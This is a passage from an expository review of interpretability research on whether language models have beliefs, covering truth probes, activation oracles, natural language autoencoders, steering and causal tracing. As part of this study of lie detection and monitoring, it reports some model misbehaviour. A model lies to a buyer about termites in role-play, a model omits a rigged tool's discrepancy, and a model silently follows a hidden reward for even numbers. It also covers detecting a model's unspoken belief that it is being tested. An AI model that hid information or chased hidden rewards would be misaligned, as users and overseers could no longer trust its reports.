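$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Suppose a probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.2. The loss is then

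$$\big[0.9 - (1 - 0.2)\big]^2 + \min(0.9,\, 0.2)^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

Both terms are necessary. Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every sentence a probability of 0.5. Without the consistency term, it could do so by giving every sentence a probability of 0. With both terms, the losses in these two cases are 0.25 and 1, respectively. To answer the question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the example the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

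The loss would also be 0.05 if the probe gave the statement 0.2 and its negation 0.9. The method can therefore divide sentences into two groups, but it doesn't show which group is the true one. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false to the groups scored better. They suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, show which group is which. "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so conjunctions should fall more often into the false group.

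"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about short texts. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, even after correcting for their bias toward particular answers. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised method missed.

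Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if the model copied the pattern of errors but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the evidence comes from a single model.

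The method's main weakness is that many properties other than truth satisfy the same logical constraints, as Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). A probe can satisfy them by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question mentions an animal. For questions that do, the probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and do the opposite for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, just as it would be for a perfect truth probe.

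A linear probe can find such a property only if the activations encode the right combination of the property and the answer word. They may well not do this for the animal property, but they are more likely to do it for some others. If every prompt includes the opinion of someone called Alice, for instance, the model may well represent whether each answer agrees with her. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difficulty in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the answer word. The search then tends to find the next most prominent difference, so the method works if that difference is truth.

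Labels help rule out these alternatives, provided the labeled statements include cases where truth and the other property differ. When Bürger and colleagues compared methods on topics left out of training, logistic regression, which uses labels, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for contrast-consistent search, which is unsupervised. The results of contrast-consistent search also varied much more between training runs.

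### Why negation defeated early probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the best-known early probes, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, on activations from statements about several topics, each labelled true or false. Bürger and colleagues recount that its high accuracy suggested that language models represent truth internally. But the training statements were all affirmative, and despite the labels, the probe failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements. They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

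Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions instead of one. The general truth direction points from false statements to true ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones, where the false statements lie at the end that "true" would otherwise occupy. They approximate the activation for a statement as

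$$\hat{a} = \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average activation for the topic, *t_G* is the general direction and *t_P* is the polarity-sensitive one. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the topic average, each statement falls on one of four points in a plane:

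| Statement | Kind | Position (general, polarity-sensitive) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | affirmed, true | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | affirmed, false | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Peru | negated, true | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | negated, false | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements alone. The average true statement is at (1, 1) and the average false one is at (−1, −1), so the probe's direction runs along the diagonal (1, 1). The probe scores a statement by adding its two coordinates. This separates the affirmative statements perfectly, but true and false negated statements both score 0, so the probe does no better than chance on them.

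If the researcher trains on both affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive coordinate cancels out, leaving the average true statement at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0). The new probe classifies all four correctly. A probe that gave "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation the same high reading would be using the polarity-sensitive coordinate alone.

Real activations are not this tidy, and the two directions need not be equally strong. If the general direction has strength *a* and the polarity-sensitive one strength *b*, and the two are perpendicular, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of

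$$a^2 - b^2$$

and a false one the opposite. The probe therefore guesses when the strengths are equal, works when the general direction is stronger, and gets negated statements systematically wrong when the polarity-sensitive direction is stronger.

*Testing the Limits* reports all three cases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction for about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements almost perfectly reverse true and false on negated ones. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues took their measurements from a similar model, the two directions account for about equal shares. In the middle layers, the general direction dominates, and the same kind of probe classifies negated statements well. *Testing the Limits* interprets the two-dimensional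 pattern as a transitional stage in the model's processing. The early layers seem to register mainly whether Paris goes with France, and the model takes account of the "not" later.

A model may therefore have a general representation of truth even if a probe fails on negated statements at one layer, because that layer may be too early. Bao and colleagues suspected that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, but they trained their probes at one chosen layer of each model.

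Bürger and colleagues also checked whether two dimensions are enough to capture the variation related to truth. When they included both affirmative and negated statements, two directions explained more than 60% of that variation. These roughly matched the general and polarity-sensitive directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a prominent third direction.

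But two dimensions do not capture everything that distinguishes true from false statements. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, they could still separate true from false statements about cities using something specific to that topic. A probe trained on one topic may therefore learn a topic-specific cue that correlates with truth. To reduce this risk, they trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic.

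### How far truth directions carry over

Probes generalize fairly well to new topics if the statements keep the same simple form. The probe that Bürger and colleagues built around the general direction was 93.9% accurate on topics it had not seen, about the same as logistic regression. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were also absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 75.1%, while that of logistic regression fell to 70.2%.

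Statements that take some working out are harder for probes. One task in *Testing the Limits* used statements that list five cities and give the exact number in a certain country, such as Germany. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A probe trained on these statements reached 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57. With two cities, the model can apparently check two separate facts without counting, and the difficulty begins with lists of three.

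The same happened in arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with one operation did well on other one-operation equations but much worse on equations with two or three. Probes trained on equations with two operations still scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

This failure has two possible explanations. The model may represent the truth of harder statements along a different direction, which would count against uniformity. Or it may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case there is no belief to find. The result for lists of five cities supports the first explanation, because a probe trained on such lists separated true from false fairly well. The second is plausible for long equations, because true and false ones are hard to separate along any direction the researchers found. They did not check whether the model could solve the problems when asked, which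 would have helped decide between the two explanations.

Transfer from arithmetic to facts was much better. A probe trained on equations with one operation reached an average of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Equations and statements about cities have little in common except that both can be right or wrong, so this is some of the best evidence that a direction tracks correctness rather than a feature of the wording. The evidence is detailed for only one model, and applies mostly to its later layers.

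Instructions also affect the truth direction. The researchers compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two formats gave nearly perpendicular truth directions. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. With an instruction, the probe trained on one-operation equations perfectly separated true factual statements from false ones. The two formats ended in different punctuation marks, but a control with the same punctuation gave consistent results. One possible explanation is that asking a model to judge a statement triggers a process that merely reading it does not. If so, probes trained on bare statements may miss judgments that the model makes.

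Probes seem to transfer better when their training data is more varied. *Testing the Limits* cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but that transfer improved with more than 40 datasets. It also reports that Bao and colleagues found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to MMLU and TriviaQA, two collections of general knowledge questions. These cover many more subjects than cities and animals, but their questions tend to be harder and are sometimes ambiguous, so it is difficult to say which difference mattered.

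Conversations add another difficulty, because the false statement can come well before the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 statements into invented conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. In two models with about eight billion parameters each, probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in the false statement, but very poorly when a little unrelated small talk followed it. Training the probes on short conversations instead did not solve the problem.

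They suspected that the activations at the last token no longer depended much on the earlier falsehood. To test this, they ended every conversation with a phrase asking the model to consider whether it contained a lie. Probes trained on short conversations then generalized much better to longer ones, in every format. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, though less. Part of the improvement therefore came from giving all the conversations the same ending, and part from prompting the model to consider truth.

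This result shows why a failed probe does not establish that the model lacks a belief. During small talk, an estimate of whether an earlier claim is true is of little use for predicting the next token. The information may remain at earlier tokens, where attention heads can retrieve it when someone asks about the claim. In philosophical terms, the belief may not be occurrent (currently active) at the token the researchers probed.

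The two-direction probe did well on more realistic lies, but it was tested only on clear cases. Bürger and colleagues used 26 role-playing scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays a real estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. From 208 replies, the researchers selected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. The probe classified 95% of these correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8% for the probe.

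The researchers cut off each reply after its first sentence, so any lie came at the end of the text, where probes also worked in the later conversational tests. They excluded ambiguous replies, which would be common in practice.

Another obstacle to using such probes as lie detectors is the need for an average activation to subtract. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted this average separately for each topic and conversation format, which removes differences unrelated to truth. Someone checking a single conversation has no such average and would have to estimate it from similar conversations. An error in that estimate could shift every reading toward "true" or "false" even if the direction itself was right.

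### Translating activations into text

Some researchers train a second language model to describe an activation in words, rather than read a single number from it. In principle, the description could reveal both the content of a belief and the original model's attitude to it.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one design. The oracle is a language model whose prompt contains the number of the layer the activations come from, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question in plain English. The researchers rescale the activations of the model under study to match the size of the vectors at the placeholders in the oracle's early layers, and insert them there. The oracle then answers the question as it would any other. The researchers train it on tasks whose answers they already know, such as predicting the words before or after the activation, or answering questions about instructions the other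 model received.

These answers are easy to read but hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems, and also points to what it calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text that the other model was reading. Suppose the text is "Paris is in Peru" and someone asks whether the other model takes it to be true. The oracle could recover the sentence from the activation and answer "no" from its own knowledge of geography, without detecting any judgment by the other model. A control task guards against a similar problem in ordinary probes, but an oracle has far more knowledge of its own than a probe does. Bauer and colleagues improved the training in several ways, which made the oracles considerably more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

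The answers also come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports another team's finding that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. A partial remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree. This can filter out random inventions, but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

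Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a method that does not require known answers. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written explanation. The other has only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction *ĥ* close to the original *h*. The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

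$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation *h̄*. To keep the explanations readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text up to the token in question. This initial training gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

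The reconstruction test rewards the system for including whatever the activation contains, but it rewards some contents more than others. A truth direction might account for only a small part of the total variation in the activations. The explanation could then omit it and score almost as well, even if the direction strongly affects what the model writes. The test also does not require each sentence of the explanation to be true.

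Many sentences in these explanations are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed a text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but claims about what the model thinks of the text are harder to check.

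The method has nevertheless produced some useful hypotheses about what models take to be true. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The method's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate technique that traces how internal features influence the output supported this account. The explanations mentioned deception and awareness of an error only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

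In another case, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number but included code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the explanations, it knew that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This makes it more likely that the explanation described something the model was using, although the same kind of edit succeeded only about half the time in an experiment on rhymes.

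Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested when it did not say so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, so they checked whether the signs changed when they should. The explanations indicated the belief more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic. Of 50 transcripts from internal use of a coding assistant, only two showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In those two, the model may have been representing the topic of evaluations without believing that it was in one.

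Interest in such tools is growing partly because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. It also explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey worries that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve, which makes it more urgent to develop, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

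## Whether the model uses the state that was decoded

A probe that reliably separates true statements from false ones shows that the activations contain decodable information about truth, but the model might not use it. The model uses this information only if changing it in the activations changes the output in the way a change of belief should.

A network might contain unused information for ordinary reasons. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the result of an early calculation can remain readable after every component that uses it has run. Other information is a by-product, as when a vector that records which words a sentence contains will also indicate roughly how long the sentence is, even if no later layer uses the length.

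*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state, like the weather, changes over time and determines the probability of each visible symbol. An ideal observer would predict the next symbol from its credence in each hidden state. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a linear probe recovered these credences well. But even replacing the whole residual stream vector, which should have replaced the credences too, did not change the predictions to match. The model may have made its predictions in some other way.

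### Adding, removing and swapping activations

To test whether the model uses the decoded state, researchers run the model on a text, change some activations partway through, and let the remaining layers compute from the changed values.

Steering adds a direction. The researchers choose a layer and some tokens, take a vector *w* of length 1, and replace each activation *h* there with

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

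*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this version in its experiments. The number *a* sets the size of the push relative to the length of the activation *h*, so *a* = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as *h*. If *w* is a truth direction, a positive *a* pushes the statement toward "true" and a negative *a* toward "false".

Ablation removes something. To remove a direction, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along *w* and subtract that part:

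$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

If the activation *h* is (3, 4) and the direction *w* is (1, 0), removing the component along *w* leaves (0, 4). True and false statements now have the same coordinate along *w*, so later layers cannot use it to tell them apart. If the model gets worse at judging statements, it probably relied on that direction. However, later layers may never encounter a value of zero there on ordinary text. If activations average 2 along *w*, setting the coordinate to 2 removes the difference between true and false just as well and is less likely to disturb anything else. Researchers also ablate whole components, such as attention heads, by replacing their output with zeros, an average, or the output from an unrelated text. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* that there is no consensus on the best ablation method.

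Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They first ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They then ran the Chicago prompt, swapped in the Toronto activation at one token and layer, and measured how strongly the model favored "TRUE" over "FALSE". They repeated this for every token and layer.

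A convenient measure is the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is −3 in the Chicago run, 3 in the Toronto run and 0 in the patched run. The Chicago run is the baseline and the Toronto run is the counterfactual, so the normalized effect is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{baseline}}{\text{counterfactual} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5$$

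The patch moved the model halfway from one answer to the other. An effect of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it did as much as changing the city in the prompt. An average of 0.5 over many statements is harder to interpret, since the patch could have moved every answer halfway or completely reversed half of them.

The result also depends on the measure. If the patched difference were −1, the effect would be 0.33 in logits and about 0.24 in probabilities, if we assume that the model gives probability only to these two words. The effect on the model's actual answer would be 0, because the model would still answer "FALSE". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends using several measures, including a continuous one such as the logit difference.

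They also warn that patching in opposite directions tests different things. Suppose a model stores two copies of its verdict on a statement and needs only one to answer correctly. Restoring one copy in a run where both are damaged brings back the right answer, which shows that this copy is sufficient. Damaging the same copy in a normal run doesn't change the answer, because the other copy still works, so the damaged copy is not necessary. Campbell and colleagues copied activations from an honest run into a lying one, which tests whether the patched heads are sufficient for honest answers.

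### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark combined these methods in one of the first detailed studies of whether models use truth directions. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of their statements were deliberately simple. Some placed a city in a country, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and others gave the meaning of a Spanish word or compared two numbers. They also negated the statements about cities and Spanish words, joined pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier collections of claims from earlier research.

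A further dataset contained 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Marks and Tegmark included it because a model trained to predict text might represent how probable a statement is instead of whether it is true. The two are hard to separate for affirmative statements. Across the Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text, but at −0.89 when the translations were negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although that word makes the sentence false.

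The patching experiment led them to the last word of the statement and the period after it. They then recorded activations at the period while the model read bare statements, without being asked to judge them. In the 13-billion-parameter model they used layer 15.

In a plot of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups for the two larger models. The separation appeared in the early-to-middle layers for simple statements and in later layers for structurally more complex ones, such as statements joined by "and", as one would expect if the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole.

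The directions that separated true from false statements did not always agree across datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and aligned in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were also opposite in this model, but aligned in the largest one. The smallest model grouped these comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, and that larger models and later layers also represent truth. This is consistent with the two directions that Bürger and colleagues later described.

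To test whether the model used these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted them at the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it changed the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. The model then had to label translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as TRUE or FALSE. The effects below are normalized as before, but with differences in probability instead of logits, and with the average true and false statements as the endpoints.

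| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
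| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned only from statements about cities could thus almost reverse the model's judgments about Spanish vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model uses something the two subjects have in common.

It is less clear that the model is using a representation of truth. Intervening with the direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved the smaller of the two models 70% of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE", although probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some datasets. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they point to the close match between truth and probability in the translations they tested. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would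 have been more informative. They also acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from properties such as being commonly believed.

The table also shows that a method can classify statements well without having a strong effect on the model's output. All the methods classified the translations about equally well, but logistic regression produced much weaker effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on translations, but in the same model it reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26.

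Part of the advantage of the difference of means may come from the scaling rule. The rule makes the push along a logistic-regression direction only as long as the projection of the difference of means onto that direction. This push is usually shorter than the difference of means and never longer, so the comparison may have favored the difference of means by giving it a larger push.

### Good probes and good steering directions

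Sadeghi and Becker made a fairer comparison by allowing every direction the same amount of side effect. They measured how much each push changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences and compared directions at the strength where this change was equal. Instead of comparing two methods, they tested a whole range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

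The matrix Σ measures how much activations vary among statements with the same label, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, this variation has little effect and the formula gives the difference of means. As λ gets smaller, the direction turns away from dimensions in which statements with the same label vary a lot, which usually makes it a better classifier.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. When they also varied the layer, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations. The advantage Marks and Tegmark found therefore probably wasn't only due to stronger steering, although Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula rather than training them by logistic regression.

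The difference makes sense because a probe is built to read information, not to change it. A good probe may subtract a dimension that carries sentence length, to cancel length's interference with the dimension that carries truth. Steering along that probe's direction then lowers the length dimension while raising the truth dimension, so the later layers receive a representation of a statement that seems both truer and shorter. If steering along a probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use the information, and the researchers may have chosen a poor direction for steering.

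The same caution applies to attention heads. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential 2023 method in which Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. This is a reasonable way to narrow down hundreds of heads, but it assumes that the heads easiest to read also matter for the output.

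Mendozza and Søgaard tested both the residual stream and single attention heads against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They found that steering along probe directions reliably changed what large models did, which they count as evidence of use. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it partly with calibrated probes, whose scores are meant to work as probabilities. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard think these results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires only that a state play the basic causal role of a belief.

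Positive results for a single head are more specific than results for the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many components. But a head that passes these tests might only be copying what other components computed. Reliably changing a model's behavior also meets only a weak version of the use criterion. The stronger version requires the behavior to change in the way the new belief implies.

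### A belief that stays readable where changing it has no effect

Testing the stronger version requires a task in which each belief implies a particular action. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, a model is given three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one without being told the user's preferences, and is then shown which flight the user preferred.

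An ideal assistant would have a credence in every possible set of preferences θ and update it after each choice *c* using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

If the user chooses an expensive but short flight, preferences for short flights become more probable. The assistant then uses these probabilities to recommend the flight with the highest expected value to the user. A simple program can calculate both the probabilities and the recommendation, so the researchers knew which recommendation should follow from any belief they put into a model.

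One study compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned one on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the flights users actually preferred. The first version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. From the middle layers onward, probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, though more precisely from the first.

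The intervention replaced the belief that a model held before the last round. For a belief such as "this user wants short flights", the researchers averaged the activations from the 500 training examples where that belief should be strongest. They mixed this average *v* half and half with the model's own activations:

$$h' = 0.5\,h + 0.5\,v$$

They did this across eight layers, at the token that revealed the user's fourth choice and at the next 32 tokens. The new belief would change the ideal assistant's recommendation in about a third of cases. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the correct flight in those cases and how often it kept its recommendation in the others, then averaged the two rates to get a balanced accuracy. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

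At layers 18 to 25, the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations reached 0.77. Inserting a random vector of the same length barely changed the model's answers. Among cases that called for a new recommendation, the model changed its answer in 66% of those where the new belief differed least from the old one and 88% of those where it differed most. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the decoded state than a reversed true-or-false answer is, because the model had to change its answer in the right cases and keep it in the rest.

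In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it no longer changed the recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as evidence that decodable information need not have a causal role. However, the model may still have used the belief. The researchers edited it at tokens well before the one where the model gives its recommendation, and attention heads may already have copied the relevant information from those tokens by the upper layers. The belief could then remain decodable at the earlier tokens even after the model had used it.

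The version trained on users' actual choices reached only 0.52, close to the score for never responding. The researchers suggest that it does not use the beliefs it encodes. When they entered its decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula, the results agreed with the assistant 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations, so the model seems to contain useful information that it doesn't fully use. But the researchers had chosen the layers and tokens to suit the other version, which may have put this one at a disadvantage. When they inserted beliefs from the better version into this one, its score rose to 0.61, so it does not ignore such information completely.

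The method of intervention also made a large difference. Adding a direction instead of mixing in an average activation reached at most 0.59, even in the better version. In preliminary tests on one preference, editing 4 tokens instead of 32 reduced the share of correct switches from 82% to 24%. Someone who had tried only the weaker interventions might have concluded that the model hardly used its beliefs. On other models, the same intervention had a smaller effect (a version of Llama-3.1 8B) or almost none (a version of Qwen-2.5 7B), although the beliefs were decodable in both.

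### Whether an intervention changes a belief

A successful intervention can still be misleading if it creates activations that never occur naturally. The later layers learned to process activations from ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance how they will respond to unnatural ones. A strong enough push could change the answer by disrupting the network or by activating a pathway it normally doesn't use. Patching has a milder version of this problem. When an experimenter inserts Toronto's activation at the end of the sentence about Chicago, the earlier tokens still represent Chicago, so the model processes a combination of activations that no real sentence would produce. Methods that learn which subspace to swap can create misleading effects of their own.

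Random vectors are a useful control because they show whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker's limit on side effects is another, though they note that two interventions that disturb neutral sentences equally may not disturb the task equally.

Steering might change the model's answer word without changing its belief. In Marks and Tegmark's prompts, the right answer for a true statement was always "TRUE", so steering that only made this word more likely would have given the same results as steering that made the model take the statement to be true. This explanation is less likely because the directions came from bare statements, which the model read without being asked for a verdict, and because they steered the model at the end of the statement, before the request for a verdict. Asking "Is this statement false?" would be a better test, since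 making the model believe the statement should then make it more likely to answer "no".

The flight experiment largely avoids the problem. The models answered with a flight number, and the same inserted belief should lead to flight 1 in some cases and flight 3 in others, depending on the flights offered. Making one number more likely could not alone produce a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on uncertainty are harder to interpret. They steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept giving the same wrong answer. This difference could mean that the steering interacted with how sure the model was. It could also mean that steering merely made the words "I don't know" more likely, which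 would also have the largest effect where no other answer had a big lead.

Effects beyond the answer word are more convincing evidence that the model uses the decoded state. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to get better at its tasks in general when its beliefs change from false to true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined a narrower effect, using wrong answers that a model had given but rejected when asked about them separately. When the model continued writing after one of these answers, steering its belief about whether the answer was correct changed whether it took the answer back and whether it tried to check it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering competing beliefs while a model reasons can also change its final answer.

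Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether changing one belief affects others. They moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and measured whether the representation of a related hypothesis moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that it does, and that these directions are part of how a model draws inferences from what it has read. An effect on the answer word alone could not explain this, because the researchers measured the internal state for the hypothesis. However, the probes also often responded to sentences that should have had no bearing on whether the hypothesis was true. A model that used such a state would be using something less selective than a belief should be.

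## Where standing beliefs sit in the weights

The interventions described so far changed activations, but a standing belief, such as the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, would have to be in the weights. Researchers have looked for the weights responsible by tracing how the network recalls a fact, and by rewriting parts of the network to see whether the recalled fact changes.

### Tracing a fact through three runs

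Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that measures how much one activation contributes to recalling a fact. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store its activations.
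- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about and usually gets the city wrong.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. The remaining layers compute from there.

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the restored run. The noise has a total effect of 0.80, and the indirect effect of the restored activation is

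$$P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} = 0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45$$

Resetting this one activation therefore undoes a little over half of the damage. The activation must carry information about the Space Needle that the later layers use.

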